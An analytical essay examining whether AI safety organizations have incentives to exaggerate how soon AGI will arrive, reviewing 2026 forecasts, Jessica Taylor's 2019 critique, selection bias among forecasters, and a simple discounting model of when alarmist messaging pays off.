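# Does Short-Timeline Messaging Work Against AI Safety Organizations' Own Long-Run Interests?

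## What short-timeline messaging is and who sends it

Short-timeline messaging is the practice of telling the public, donors or prospective recruits that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will probably exist within a few years, or ten at most. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Many of the people who send this message work for organizations that exist to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. Critics suspect that urgency suits those organizations because it brings in money, recruits and attention, as the AI researcher Jessica Taylor argued in a 2019 essay. Defenders answer that the organizations have no reason to exaggerate because doing so would damage them in the long run.

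A student who applies in December 2026 for an American doctorate in AI safety can expect to graduate in 2032 or 2033, since the degree usually takes five or six years. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's entire research staff would likely arrive during 2027, the year she would enrol. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reviews forecasts from five groups of experts. It describes AGI before 2030 as within the range of expert opinion, but adds that none of the forecasts seems especially reliable. After reading both, she could reasonably decide that the degree will come too late to matter. Nobody knows whether she would be right, because nobody knows when AGI will arrive. But even without knowing the date, we can make some progress on whether the people advising her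 had a motive to exaggerate how close AGI is.

### The organizations

In this dispute, a safety organization is a nonprofit, research group, campaign or training program whose stated purpose is to reduce risks from advanced AI. The phrase "AI safety" could cover much more, but Mother Jones observed in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) that a small circle of nonprofits worried mainly about existential risk (human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control) has nearly monopolized it.

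Members of that circle do different jobs. Lifland and Halstead work for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and in 2025 published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which humans lose control of AI development. The project is funded entirely by donations and grants, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki entry *AI Futures Project*. METR tests what the most capable models can do, and four of its staff spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A METR staff member told Mother Jones that the group takes no money from AI companies, to limit pressure on its findings, though METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people who work at those companies. Campaign groups such as PauseAI and ControlAI press governments to halt or restrict AI development. Training and fellowship programs bring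 in newcomers. BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses, and MATS pairs aspiring researchers with mentors. A few philanthropic funders support many of these groups, the largest being Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025.

Frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable models, employ many safety researchers but are not safety organizations. Their executives send much the same message. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. The companies may also gain when outside groups send the message. In November 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, repeated his earlier complaint that scenarios like *AI 2027* are "practically marketing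 materials" for companies that want people to believe AGI is imminent so that they can raise money. If he is right, a nonprofit's message partly benefits those companies, which would be a reason to criticize the message but gives the nonprofit no motive to send it.

Safety organizations also differ in the timelines they give. Paul Christiano, a researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, said in a personal capacity in autumn 2026 that there was "a reasonable chance" of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of a government within six months. Mother Jones called this an outlier even among people who fear AI takeover, most of whom think in terms of a few years.

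### Current forecasts and their definitions

Two people who name different years for AGI may not disagree, because they may have different events in mind. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a newsletter of November 2026, lists several events that people conflate: when someone develops a system with particular abilities, when AI transforms the physical world, when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and when everyone is dead. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting site Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute all forecast when AI will reach particular abilities, but they set different thresholds.

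The AI Futures Project uses a series of increasingly difficult milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) defined the Automated Coder milestone as the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, then had a median forecast of mid-2028 for this milestone, and Eli Lifland had a median of mid-2030, meaning each thought it as likely as not to have happened by that date. The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone is harder, requiring that the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human research team in the world working without AI. The project's term for AGI is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

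By 10 November 2026 the project's forecasters all expected the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and Lifland and colleagues put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Both figures assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The project settled on that assumption in August, when AI Futures Project staff admitted that they had not been clear about it and that some of them had been assuming different things. A student who hears only "2027" can easily miss that the forecast describes what happens if governments and companies don't intervene, and that the forecasters are urging them to intervene.

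The November forecast also relies heavily on METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical pace, with AI itself responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speedup attributable to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup that large by November. Their extrapolations now put the Superhuman AI Researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. However, Anthropic had redacted the most important data behind METR's estimate, and when OpenAI published richer data about its own models, it found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure, as Mother Jones reported. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the update but still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under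 50%.

Metaculus pools predictions from anyone. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord reproduces the site's estimate for when AGI will arrive and calls it very broad. A chart in the essay shows the average at about five years away. To count as AGI, a system must pass a long adversarial Turing test, do well on academic and programming benchmarks, and be able to direct a robot in assembling a model car. Most definitions of AGI leave out this last, physical task.

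The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which draws on a survey from April and May 2026, defines AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median panelist saw an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median forecast was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

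The wording about what the panel "would agree" has confused people. Some of the Institute's questions ask panelists to predict their colleagues' eventual verdict, so that the question has a definite answer later. In November 2025, a critic objected that the Institute had reported such answers as plain probabilities, in a discussion of *Introducing LEAP* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where much of the safety community debates. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best matched events, which is not the same as giving rapid progress a 23% chance. The Institute changed the wording of its report.

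So the student can find forecasts that put AGI in her first year, later in her degree, or in the middle of her career. Different definitions of AGI explain only part of this spread. The AI Futures Project's bar for AGI is about as high as the Institute's, since matching top experts is harder than beating a 90th-percentile professional, but its forecasters expect AGI some twenty years sooner. Timing may explain a little more, because the panel answered months before METR published its findings on Anthropic. Most of the rest looks like disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

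### How "short" came to mean under five years

The meaning of "short" has also changed. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described the shift in *"Long" Timelines to Advanced AI Have Gotten Crazy Short*, which BlueDot Impact now circulates as course material. Ord retells her account. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people with short timelines expected advanced AI in roughly 10 to 20 years, and they argued that work should start now because preparation takes so long. People with long timelines saw no sign of AGI in the next 30 years, if it came this century at all. Today "short" usually means under five years, and many of those who argue for long timelines expect human-level AI in 10 or 20. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, is now considered to have long timelines because his median forecast for the full automation of remote work is 2045, which would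 have been near the edge of the short range before ChatGPT.

Metaculus forecasters moved in the same direction. Their average estimate fell from about 50 years away to about 5 within a five-year window, according to an 80,000 Hours chart in Ord's essay. A group that warned of "short timelines" in 2018 and warns of them now has therefore made two different claims, and the absence of a catastrophe in the meantime counts against neither. Judging the group's record requires knowing what it predicted and by what date.

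### Sincere, selective and exaggerated claims

People who accuse safety organizations of hype, and people who defend them, tend to treat three different acts as one.

The simplest form of short-timeline messaging is stating a forecast that one believes. A sincere forecast can still be badly wrong. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the AI Futures Project and METR have led people to expect far too much. He finds that the length of real research task that AI can handle inside OpenAI, at an 80% success rate, grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* had projected. He also calls the forecasters honest and says that they did their best without real-world data. Sincere forecasts can also err in the other direction. When Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, many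 readers accused him of believing the AI companies' hype. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored his own forecasts and found that he had expected too little. He also reports that other forecasters underestimated progress, superforecasters most of all. Willingness to revise a forecast in the inconvenient direction is a modest sign of sincerity. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that tracks named forecasters, noted that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

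Selective emphasis is harder to judge. A forecast of AGI normally spreads probability over many years, rising quickly to a peak and then trailing off over decades. The most likely single year, the mode, therefore comes before the median. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo's mode for AI as good as top experts was 2028 and his median was 2030. He gave a 27% chance of it happening by 2028, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. He could truthfully have told an audience either that 2028 was the most likely year or that AGI would probably not arrive by then.

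*AI 2027* is the best-known example of short-timeline messaging. Kokotajlo's median was close to 2027 when the writing began, as Lifland recalled in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), but it had moved to 2028 by publication. The scenario kept the earlier year because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal year and changing the text would have been annoying, as its co-author, the blogger Scott Alexander, explained at the launch in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Despite this disclosure, several newspapers later compared the old mode with a new median as though they were the same kind of number. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* tried to clear up the confusion and conceded that the project had not displayed its medians prominently.

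A reasonable argument for stressing the early years is that the world will be least ready for AGI if it comes soon, so it makes sense to prepare for that possibility more than its probability alone would justify. Ord accepts this argument, and his median for AI that transforms the world is 2038. He worries about naming a single year. Academics may hope that listeners take it as a median, but in his experience most people take it as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

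Exaggeration means presenting AGI as nearer, or more certain, than one's own evidence supports. A group would be exaggerating if its staff privately expected AGI around 2040 but told donors 2028. So would a speaker who gives a year a 27% chance, knows that her audience thinks it probable, and doesn't correct them. By that standard, Marcus has not shown that *AI 2027* was an exaggeration, whatever its merits as a prediction, because its lead author's published probabilities matched his stated view. A forecaster who works among alarmed colleagues, for alarmed donors, may also come to sincerely believe a date that is too early. AI Futures Project forecasters acknowledged a similar possibility in August 2026, when they wrote that they might have been "subconsciously biased" towards confirming their existing views when they chose their model's inputs. This is an ordinary hazard of forecasting,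 and they took steps against it, but the charge against safety organizations covers unintended overstatement too.

The defence of the organizations is that a group which exaggerates will later lose researchers, exhaust its staff and ruin its credibility, so a group that cares about its own future will refrain. For this to work, the harm has to fall on the group that sent the message, and it has to matter more to the people running the group than the money and attention they gain in the meantime. The student's case shows why that is not obvious. If she gives up the doctorate and AGI does not arrive, she is left without the degree, and the organization that advised her may never learn of it. If one group's date passes without incident, the public may also stop listening to groups that never named a date. The question is which harms from short-timeline messaging fall on the sender and which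 fall on others.

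## The charge that safety organizations gain from saying AGI is near

Critics usually claim both that saying AGI is near brings safety organizations money, recruits and influence, and that these rewards lead them to forecast AGI too early. Either claim could be true without the other.

Jessica Taylor made the best-known version of the charge in "The AI Timelines Scam" (2019). Most of the essay is about the AI field as a whole, including companies and university researchers, so some parts of her argument apply to safety organizations better than other parts do.

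Taylor begins with an unnamed AI organization that claimed AGI would probably arrive within 20 years. The organization said it had to keep many of its reasons secret because they would help other people build AGI sooner. When Taylor described this to a colleague, he called it a really good lie, because nobody could disprove it. She thought he had jumped to the most likely explanation.

### Money, rivals and critics

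Taylor first argues that anyone raising money for an AI project has a reason to predict an early date, because optimistic entrepreneurs generally raise more than others and an AI project looks more valuable if AI is achievable soon. Her main example is the Human Brain Project, which she treats as a well-known failure. Its founder, Henry Markram, predicted in 2009 that he would simulate a human brain by 2019, and the European Union gave the project 1.3 billion euros. Ambitious language has been linked to funding since the field began. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, notes that John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in a grant proposal he wrote with three colleagues for a two-month summer project at Dartmouth in 1956.

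The argument arguably fits a safety nonprofit even better, though the nonprofit doesn't promise to build anything. A donor who believes that AGI will arrive around 2060 can invest her money and give later, when people understand the problem better and there may be better groups to fund. If she believes it will arrive in 2029, she has to give now, and to groups that already exist. A near date therefore raises the value of the organizations currently asking for money. One reader of Taylor's essay thought that think tanks and universities had even more reason than businesses to say that a new technology is dangerous and needs expert guidance, since they sell advice.

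That second point is about danger, however, and a technology can be dangerous without being close. A near date makes an appeal for money more urgent, but safety groups raised money before ChatGPT while saying that AGI might be 10 or 20 years away.

Taylor then discusses the American response to a rival, Japan's Fifth Generation project. The Japanese government began the project in 1982 to create AI using computers that ran logic programs on many processors at once, and spent about $400 million on it ($730 million in 2019 dollars). American companies responded by forming a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and the Defense Department started a long-term program. The Japanese project missed many of its goals. When it wound down in 1992, the New York Times reported that some American computer scientists said privately that colleagues had perhaps overstated the threat to get more research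 money from Washington.

This is Taylor's best historical example because people in the field described the motive as well as the mistake, but it rests on anonymous remarks about unnamed colleagues. She also cites the "missile gap", the false claim that the Soviet Union was ahead of the United States in nuclear missiles, and calls it an Air Force lie. One reader pointed out that the source she linked described failed intelligence and political manipulation, which is not quite the same as a lie.

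An argument Taylor had heard in conversations about AI risk reminded her of these episodes. The argument was that someone else, perhaps DeepMind or China, would build AGI soon and wouldn't make it safe, so "we" had to build it first. This is a reason to build AGI, which most safety organizations don't try to do. Today it fits the frontier labs much better than it fits PauseAI, which wants everyone to stop. But one part of it does apply to safety organizations, the idea that an approaching threat justifies giving more money to whoever offers protection from it.

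The last part of the argument concerns how critics are treated. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the AI techniques of the day would not lead to general intelligence. He recalled that AI researchers at MIT, where he taught, "dared not be seen having lunch with me". Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, disagreed with Dreyfus but made a point of eating with him in public. Taylor thought that Gary Marcus was getting similar treatment in 2018. Prominent researchers told him that everyone already knew the limits of deep learning, the method behind modern AI, and that he shouldn't criticize it without offering an alternative. Taylor argued that if every critic has to propose a better route to AGI, nobody can simply say that AGI is far away.

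That example is weak, because the researchers who criticized Marcus were not promoting short timelines. Yann LeCun, one of them, regularly told the public that truly intelligent machines were very far off. Zachary Lipton, another, replied to Taylor that she had quoted him slightly out of context and that he was considerably more skeptical of near-term AGI than Marcus was. Other readers thought the researchers were mostly annoyed that Marcus claimed to have said it first. Taylor added notes acknowledging Lipton's reply and saying that some critics promoted the opposite of short timelines, but she maintained that the way they argued still protected the belief that AGI was near.

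These analogies show that people sometimes overpromise to get funding, exaggerate a rival's strength and shun a critic. They can't show how often this happens, because Taylor chose projects that failed and doesn't discuss any that raised money by promising an early date and then met it. The analogies also don't show that safety organizations behave this way. The only example in the essay that might involve one is the secretive organization at the start.

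Secrecy makes a forecast hard to check, but there can be honest reasons for it. One reader pointed out that openly discussing whether a nuclear bomb was possible would have had drawbacks. Another suggested a compromise, in which a forecaster publishes her probabilities, says roughly what share of her reasoning she is holding back, and explains the rest. The AI Futures Project now comes close to this by publishing its model, its inputs and its forecasters' medians. But outsiders still have to take part of the project's November forecast on trust because of Anthropic's redactions.

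### Overstating without lying

Taylor thought most of the distortion came from motives that people did not recognize in themselves, and she accepted that many people were sincerely confused. She said explicitly that she was not accusing most people of consciously lying. She also did not claim to be certain that AGI was more than 20 years away.

Taylor's language made this easy to miss, because she called short timelines a "scam" and said that people were "being duped into believing a lie". One critic objected to using such words for the honest reporting of unconsciously biased reasoning, and said that Taylor would be offended if someone described her essay that way. Taylor replied that she didn't know how far Bernie Madoff was aware of lying to his investors, but that he ran a pyramid scheme that worked the same way whatever he believed.

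The critic was right about the word, since most people hear "scam" as an accusation of intent. But Taylor's point about Madoff matters for the defence of safety organizations, which assumes that somebody weighs the gains from exaggerating against the later damage. A forecaster who sincerely expects AGI in 2028 doesn't weigh the damage her employer will suffer in 2035 if she is wrong, because she doesn't expect to be wrong. Two ordinary processes could produce a forecast like hers without anyone making that calculation.

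An organization's interests can bias its staff's views on AGI timelines through motivated reasoning, which means holding evidence to a lower standard when we want its conclusion to be true. Suppose an employee of a training program reads two forecasts. The first puts AGI in 2029, which makes her job look vital, so she sends it to her colleagues. The second puts it in 2045, so she looks for errors and finds some, as she would in any AGI forecast, and she does all this without saying anything she doesn't believe. If senior colleagues and funders also expect AGI soon, agreeing with them will be more comfortable than arguing.

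Someone who works on AI safety has a professional reason to want AGI to be near, but also a personal reason to want it to be far off. Most people would rather not believe that a catastrophe is a few years away, especially if they have children or hope to retire. Nobody has measured which motive is stronger.

The other process is selection, which requires no bias in anyone's reasoning. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people read the same evidence. Twenty conclude that AGI will arrive within five years, 30 expect it in five to 20 years, and 50 expect it later than that. If half of the first group, a tenth of the second and one person from the third go to work in AI safety, the field gets 14 new staff. Ten of them, or 71%, expect AGI within five years, compared with 20% of the original 100. Even if all 14 reasoned well and speak honestly, a journalist who asks them for a date will hear much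 earlier answers, on average, than one who asks the whole group.

There is some old evidence of this effect among AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* analyzed a collection of public predictions about human-level AI and found that the median AGI researcher expected it around two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside that subfield. People who think AGI is achievable soon are more likely to choose to work on it. AI Impacts points out that this becomes a problem only when the groups make different numbers of predictions. In this collection they did, with 13 of the 41 statements since 2000 coming from AGI researchers, who are a small minority of the field. About 80% of the surveys on record targeted AI or AGI researchers.

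However, AGI researchers might expect AGI sooner because they know more about it. AI Impacts accepts that this is hard to rule out, so it treats the two-decade gap as a rough upper limit on the bias. The data also predate today's AI systems and include few, if any, people from the organizations this dispute is about.

Selection probably affects safety organizations at least as strongly. Few people will take a job preventing an AGI catastrophe if they think AGI is a century away. As recruits become senior, they choose research topics, award grants and interview applicants, and some people inside the community worry that this narrows the range of views further. This could help explain why AI Futures Project forecasters expect AGI to arrive about twenty years earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's panel does. But the recent record doesn't suggest that people outside the community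 forecast better. In Todd's review, superforecasters had underestimated progress the most.

### Pressures towards long timelines

Taylor's critics also argued that she had looked at only one side. One compared the essay to listing all the reasons Americans are biased towards the Democratic Party without considering whether similar reasons lead others to the Republicans. He thought someone could have written an equally compelling essay about bias towards long timelines. If so, Taylor's examples are weak evidence of an overall bias towards short timelines, because we would expect to find such examples either way.

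His side had plenty to point to in 2019. The prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, LeCun and Rodney Brooks had publicly said that AGI was far away. Predicting it soon could make a researcher sound like a crank, and some feared that hype would damage the field's credibility. A researcher could also attract funding by promising that specialized AI would transform industry, and avoid awkward questions about extinction by calling AGI a distant prospect.

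Taylor accepted that researchers feel pressure to hold mainstream opinions, which at the time included medium and long timelines. But she said she could not have written an equally compelling essay about bias toward longer timelines without lying. She argued that courts hear one side's case at a time, and that some cases are stronger than others.

Taylor's critics seem to have the stronger argument about the AI field of 2019. She showed that one pressure existed but never compared it with the opposite pressure. One critic suggested asking AI researchers which opinions they would feel uncomfortable stating in public, which would have been a better test than trading examples.

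An academic who predicts AGI by 2029 may still get strange looks from colleagues, but a new employee at a safety nonprofit would probably get them for predicting 2060. When most colleagues, mentors and funders expect AGI soon, the fear of sounding foolish pushes people towards early dates. The charge is therefore more plausible for today's safety organizations than for the researchers Taylor was writing about.

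### Whether the motive matters

A strong motive to make a claim doesn't make the claim false. Another objection in the discussion was that bias in the business community is not evidence about whether AGI is near, since people can believe true things for bad reasons. The sensible course is to examine the technical arguments and ignore the motives of the people making them.

Taylor had anticipated this. She wrote that nobody can assess the technical arguments alone, because we all depend on other people to decide which papers are accurate and which ones we see. This is especially true of non-experts. A student deciding whether to start a doctorate can't check METR's estimate, so she has to decide how far to trust METR, and its staff's friendships with people at the AI companies are relevant to that. Those friendships matter much less to someone who can rebuild the forecast from the data.

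In 2019 one participant in the discussion doubted the excitement about AI and expected public opinion and funding to collapse. In 2025 the same participant returned to say that this had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical impact. Whatever their incentives, those who called AI drastically underrated had been right about the direction, although "AGI" may have been the wrong word for what was coming. Taylor agreed that she had underestimated progress. She still stood by her prediction that no AI would rapidly improve itself and overwhelm the world by 2037, and said her real target had been the belief that one would.

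None of this shows that the people she accused of bias were unbiased, because a biased forecaster can be right. The 20-year claim that she called a probable lie runs until about 2039, so it remains open. But a reader in 2019 who corrected for the bias by assuming slower progress would have been further from the truth.

### The missing evidence of a gain

No published study appears to show that predicting AGI soon has raised a safety organization's income or brought it more applicants.

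Much of the evidence people cite concerns AI companies. *AGI Hype*, an exploratory essay, describes the industry's AGI talk as marketing, a fundraising tool and a way to draw policymakers away from issues such as intellectual property and algorithmic transparency. That may be a fair account of some executives, but it doesn't cover the finances of a nonprofit that tells people not to build AGI. According to the record on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that concerns about human extinction from AI can't be a corporate publicity stunt because they go back decades, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He accepted that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. The history he described counters the claim that companies invented the danger, but it doesn't show whether the dates safety groups now give are too early.

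The evidence that safety organizations gain from saying AGI is near is indirect. *AI 2027* attracted much attention, and its early date probably helped, but its storytelling and well-known authors may have helped too. Some students have left university for safety jobs, which suggests that urgency can motivate people but not that any organization exaggerated to recruit them. Even a jump in donations would be hard to interpret, because public interest in AI has surged since ChatGPT and would have helped safety groups whatever dates they gave.

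The best evidence about donors comes from the largest, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In 2016 it was investigating the risks of advanced AI and wanted to improve its thinking about timelines. Muehlhauser (2016) studied past AI forecasts for it, partly because it had encountered the view that people had repeatedly overhyped AI. A major funder's interest in timelines gives applicants a reason to care how near AGI looks, but this funder was also checking for the exaggeration that Taylor described.

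A nonprofit could test part of the charge by sending two versions of an appeal to randomly chosen halves of its mailing list. One would emphasize the most likely year for AGI, and the other the later median. Both could be truthful, as Kokotajlo's mode and median were. If the first version raised much more money, we would know that ordinary donors reward an early date. We would learn less about Coefficient Giving, which has been studying timelines for itself since at least 2016.

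## The reply that exaggeration would damage the organizations themselves

Suppose a nonprofit ran that experiment, and the appeal with the earlier year raised far more money. Defenders of safety organizations could still reply that the damage would come later, and that a group that wants to matter in ten years would not accept it in exchange for money now. Taylor, who made the charge, accepted part of this. She thought that exaggerated threats weaken a community's ability to respond to real ones, as in the story of the boy who cried wolf. So the two sides largely agree that exaggeration does harm, but they disagree about whether the prospect of that harm is enough to stop organizations from exaggerating.

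### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the reply goes like this:

1. A safety organization wants lasting influence over how people develop AI.
2. Exaggerating how near AGI is would reduce that influence. Fewer people would train as researchers, staff would burn out, talented people would leave for frontier labs, and the public would stop listening once the predicted dates had passed.
3. The organization that exaggerated would suffer this harm itself.
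4. The harm would exceed the money, recruits and attention that the exaggeration brought in.
5. So exaggerating would be irrational, and we should not expect organizations to do it.

All four kinds of harm take time to appear. If a group persuades our student to skip her doctorate, it loses a researcher it might have hired in 2033. A failed prediction does no damage until its date arrives. But donations can arrive within weeks of an appeal, so whether the harm exceeds the gain depends on how much the organization's leaders care about later years.

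The conclusion also requires that somebody foresee the harm and weigh it before deciding what to say, and the list leaves this out.

### Researchers who remembered the AI winters

Some people do seem to have weighed this risk. In the 2019 discussion of Taylor's essay, one participant argued that AI researchers leaned towards long timelines because many feared losing credibility and funding if the excitement about AI collapsed. The fear was strongest among those who had lived through the "AI winters", periods in the 1970s and from the late 1980s when disappointed funders cut their support. These researchers associated short timelines with hype and considered long ones more scientifically respectable.

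This supports the reply well, because it describes people who became more careful after seeing the penalty for overpromising. But a researcher who remembered the 1980s had a career of several decades to protect. Most safety organizations are much younger, and few of their staff have lost a job because a field's promises failed. Caution was also the mainstream opinion in 2019, so these researchers risked little by being cautious.

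Fear of a collapse doesn't necessarily make people more accurate, either. The participant who in 2019 expected public opinion and funding to collapse later admitted to having been far too pessimistic. Fear of looking foolish later might stop people from exaggerating, but it could also stop them from saying something surprising and true.

### The case for not debating dates

The leader of PauseAI US, which protests and lobbies for an indefinite pause in frontier AI development, thinks safety advocates should talk much less about dates. In *Enough about AI timelines*, Elmore (2025) argued that people had known for at least two years that the risk of an AI catastrophe was too high and too close, and that it was time to work on solutions. She didn't endorse any timeline because she didn't think the answer would change what she did. She thought a pause was worth having whether AGI was three years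 away or ten, and that a plan that changes with every new forecast is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing.

She had seen people make bad decisions because of timelines. Some gave up projects that might not reach their best results until 2029 and spent months looking for faster ones, which turned out to be worse. They treated the median date for AGI as a deadline, ignoring both the good a project does along the way and the large chance that AGI arrives later. Others came to PauseAI for career advice already convinced that a doctorate was "ruled out".

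Elmore also thought dates were a poor way to persuade people, because they frighten newcomers without helping them act and let skeptics quibble with the forecast instead of facing the evidence of danger. She wanted the public to understand that AI development is dangerous and needs great caution, and she didn't think the exact level of urgency mattered much. She advised, "Talk less about timelines and more about calling your Representatives."

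Another reader warned that when people hear AGI might be five or even ten years away, they can decide that nobody has to act yet. A commenter called titotal asked whether people would stop taking a group seriously after its bold prediction proved wrong.

titotal also raised a harm that the reply doesn't mention. An investor who becomes convinced that AGI is near, but not that it is dangerous, might rush to put money into building it. Ben West had worried about this before publishing a paper that he suspected Elmore had in mind. Afterwards he saw little sign of it. The venture capitalists who became excited seemed to want start-ups that build products on top of existing models, and he noticed no jump in the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. He admitted that the people who contacted him were probably not a representative group.

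Elmore's argument supports the reply because she runs the kind of campaign that we might expect to benefit from public fear, yet she thinks dwelling on dates does her cause little good. Several readers thought she had gone too far. One of them, tlevin, agreed that people plan too much around a single median year, but listed several decisions that depend on rough timing. To choose a political strategy, advocates need some idea of whether the current US administration will still be in office when the most important decisions come. Philanthropists have to decide whether to spend now or later. Another reader pointed out that even a campaign for a pause has to decide how quickly to use its money and people.

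tlevin also thought that a specific forecast could help people who feel that AGI is vaguely inevitable and that they can only hope for the best. And a published model sometimes gives later dates than people hear at AI companies and Bay Area parties, in which case publishing it could make them less alarmed.

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, took a position between the two. He thought that whether AGI is two, five or 20 years away matters to decisions, but that much finer distinctions often don't. The student, for example, would probably make the same choice about her doctorate whether she expected AGI in 2028 or 2029. An organization could tell her "quite possibly within five years, but nobody knows" and leave out almost nothing she needs, since naming an exact year would mainly win it more attention.

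### When exaggeration would pay

A simple model, with income standing in for all kinds of influence, shows how much depends on the organization's patience. Suppose that short-timeline warnings raise an organization's yearly income by a fraction g for T years. Then the predicted date passes, some donors lose trust, and income stays a fraction l below its normal level permanently. The organization's leaders give each year d times the weight of the year before, where d is between 0 and 1. If d is 0.95, next year matters 95% as much as this year.

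Adding up the weighted years gives:

Gain = g(1 + d + … + d^(T−1)) = g(1 − d^T) / (1 − d)

Loss = l(d^T + d^(T+1) + …) = l·d^T / (1 − d)

Both totals have the same divisor, so alarm pays when g(1 − d^T) is greater than l·d^T.

Suppose an alarm raises income by 30% for three years and then lowers it by 30% permanently. The last column of the table shows the average time a director would stay in her job if she had the same chance of leaving every year and didn't care what happened after she left.

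| d | Gain, g(1 − d^T) | Loss, l·d^T | Does alarm pay? | Equivalent average tenure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.043 | 0.257 | No | 20 years |
| 0.85 | 0.116 | 0.184 | No | 6.7 years |
| 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.15 | Break-even | 4.8 years |
| 0.75 | 0.173 | 0.127 | Yes | 4 years |

The most patient organization in the table loses far more from alarm than it gains. Dividing the figures by 1 − d converts them to years of normal income, which gives a gain of about 0.9 years and a loss of about 5.1. The reply is correct about an organization like that. But a director who expects to leave after four years, and who doesn't care what happens to the organization afterward, gains more from alarm than she loses.

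Few directors of safety organizations are that indifferent. Most took the job because they care about the outcome, and in a small community their reputations follow them to their next job. But short-term funding can have the same effect even on a director who cares a great deal. Suppose a group depends on a single grant that it has to renew every year, and one renewal in five fails and closes the group. Then d can't be higher than 0.8, however devoted the staff are, because each year there is a 20% chance that the group won't exist to suffer the damage. That puts the group almost exactly at the break-even point. A group with several years of money in reserve can be more honest with less risk.

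A later penalty also makes alarm more likely to benefit an organization. When g and l are equal, alarm breaks even once the first bad year is discounted to half weight. At d = 0.95 that takes about 13.5 years, so even the patient organization profits from an alarm that nobody can call false for 14 years or more. In Taylor's anecdote, an organization predicted AGI within 20 years, and the threat of a failed date would have restrained almost nobody in that case. A distant date is less urgent and presumably raises less money, but with a 20-year wait the gain would only have to be 56% as large as the eventual loss for alarm to break even.

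Funders could make exaggeration less attractive by checking an organization's smaller predictions every year and cutting its income as soon as it fell behind. T would then be one and, by the same arithmetic, alarm would pay only if d were below 0.5.

The reply depends more on the assumption that the damage is permanent than on any other. If income falls by 30% for just three years and then recovers, alarm is the better choice financially at every value of d below 1, because the organization gains money first and loses the same amount later. So the reply holds only if people have long memories. tlevin raised this too, asking how well the people who make the most important AI decisions will remember what anyone said in 2025.

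The reply also assumes that early alarm uses up influence rather than building it. One of Elmore's readers raised the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that pushing for a pause too early might spoil the chance of getting one when it would matter most. Elmore answered that PauseAI would gain political capital through time and conversation, and that plans to save it for the perfect moment are generally mistaken. Another reader supported her by quoting Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who wrote in 2022 that American presidents who succeed in Congress tend to gain more influence there. But a group whose predicted year passes quietly hasn't won anything, so it is hard to see why the same effect would help it.

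Nobody has measured g or l for any safety organization, and g may be small. Ozzie Gooen, another participant in the discussion of Elmore's post, wrote in April 2025 that Open Philanthropy didn't seem convinced of short timelines. He thought a few of its employees were, but the funder was still spending a great deal on causes other than AI. If the largest donor doesn't reward predictions of early dates, exaggerating to small donors may bring in little.

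### Organizations that believe their own dates

So far the model describes an organization that knows its date is too early. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, asked whether the *AI 2027* team had honestly expected AGI so soon or had wanted to scare people with a date that felt close. If they had wanted to scare people, the post argued, they might have done humanity a disservice by exhausting their readers and crying wolf. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, answered that he honestly thought the timeline was that short. By then he saw a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, a date about a year later than the one he had given a year earlier. He added that it had been really nice, psychologically, to see his timelines lengthen, which hadn't happened between 2020 and 2024.

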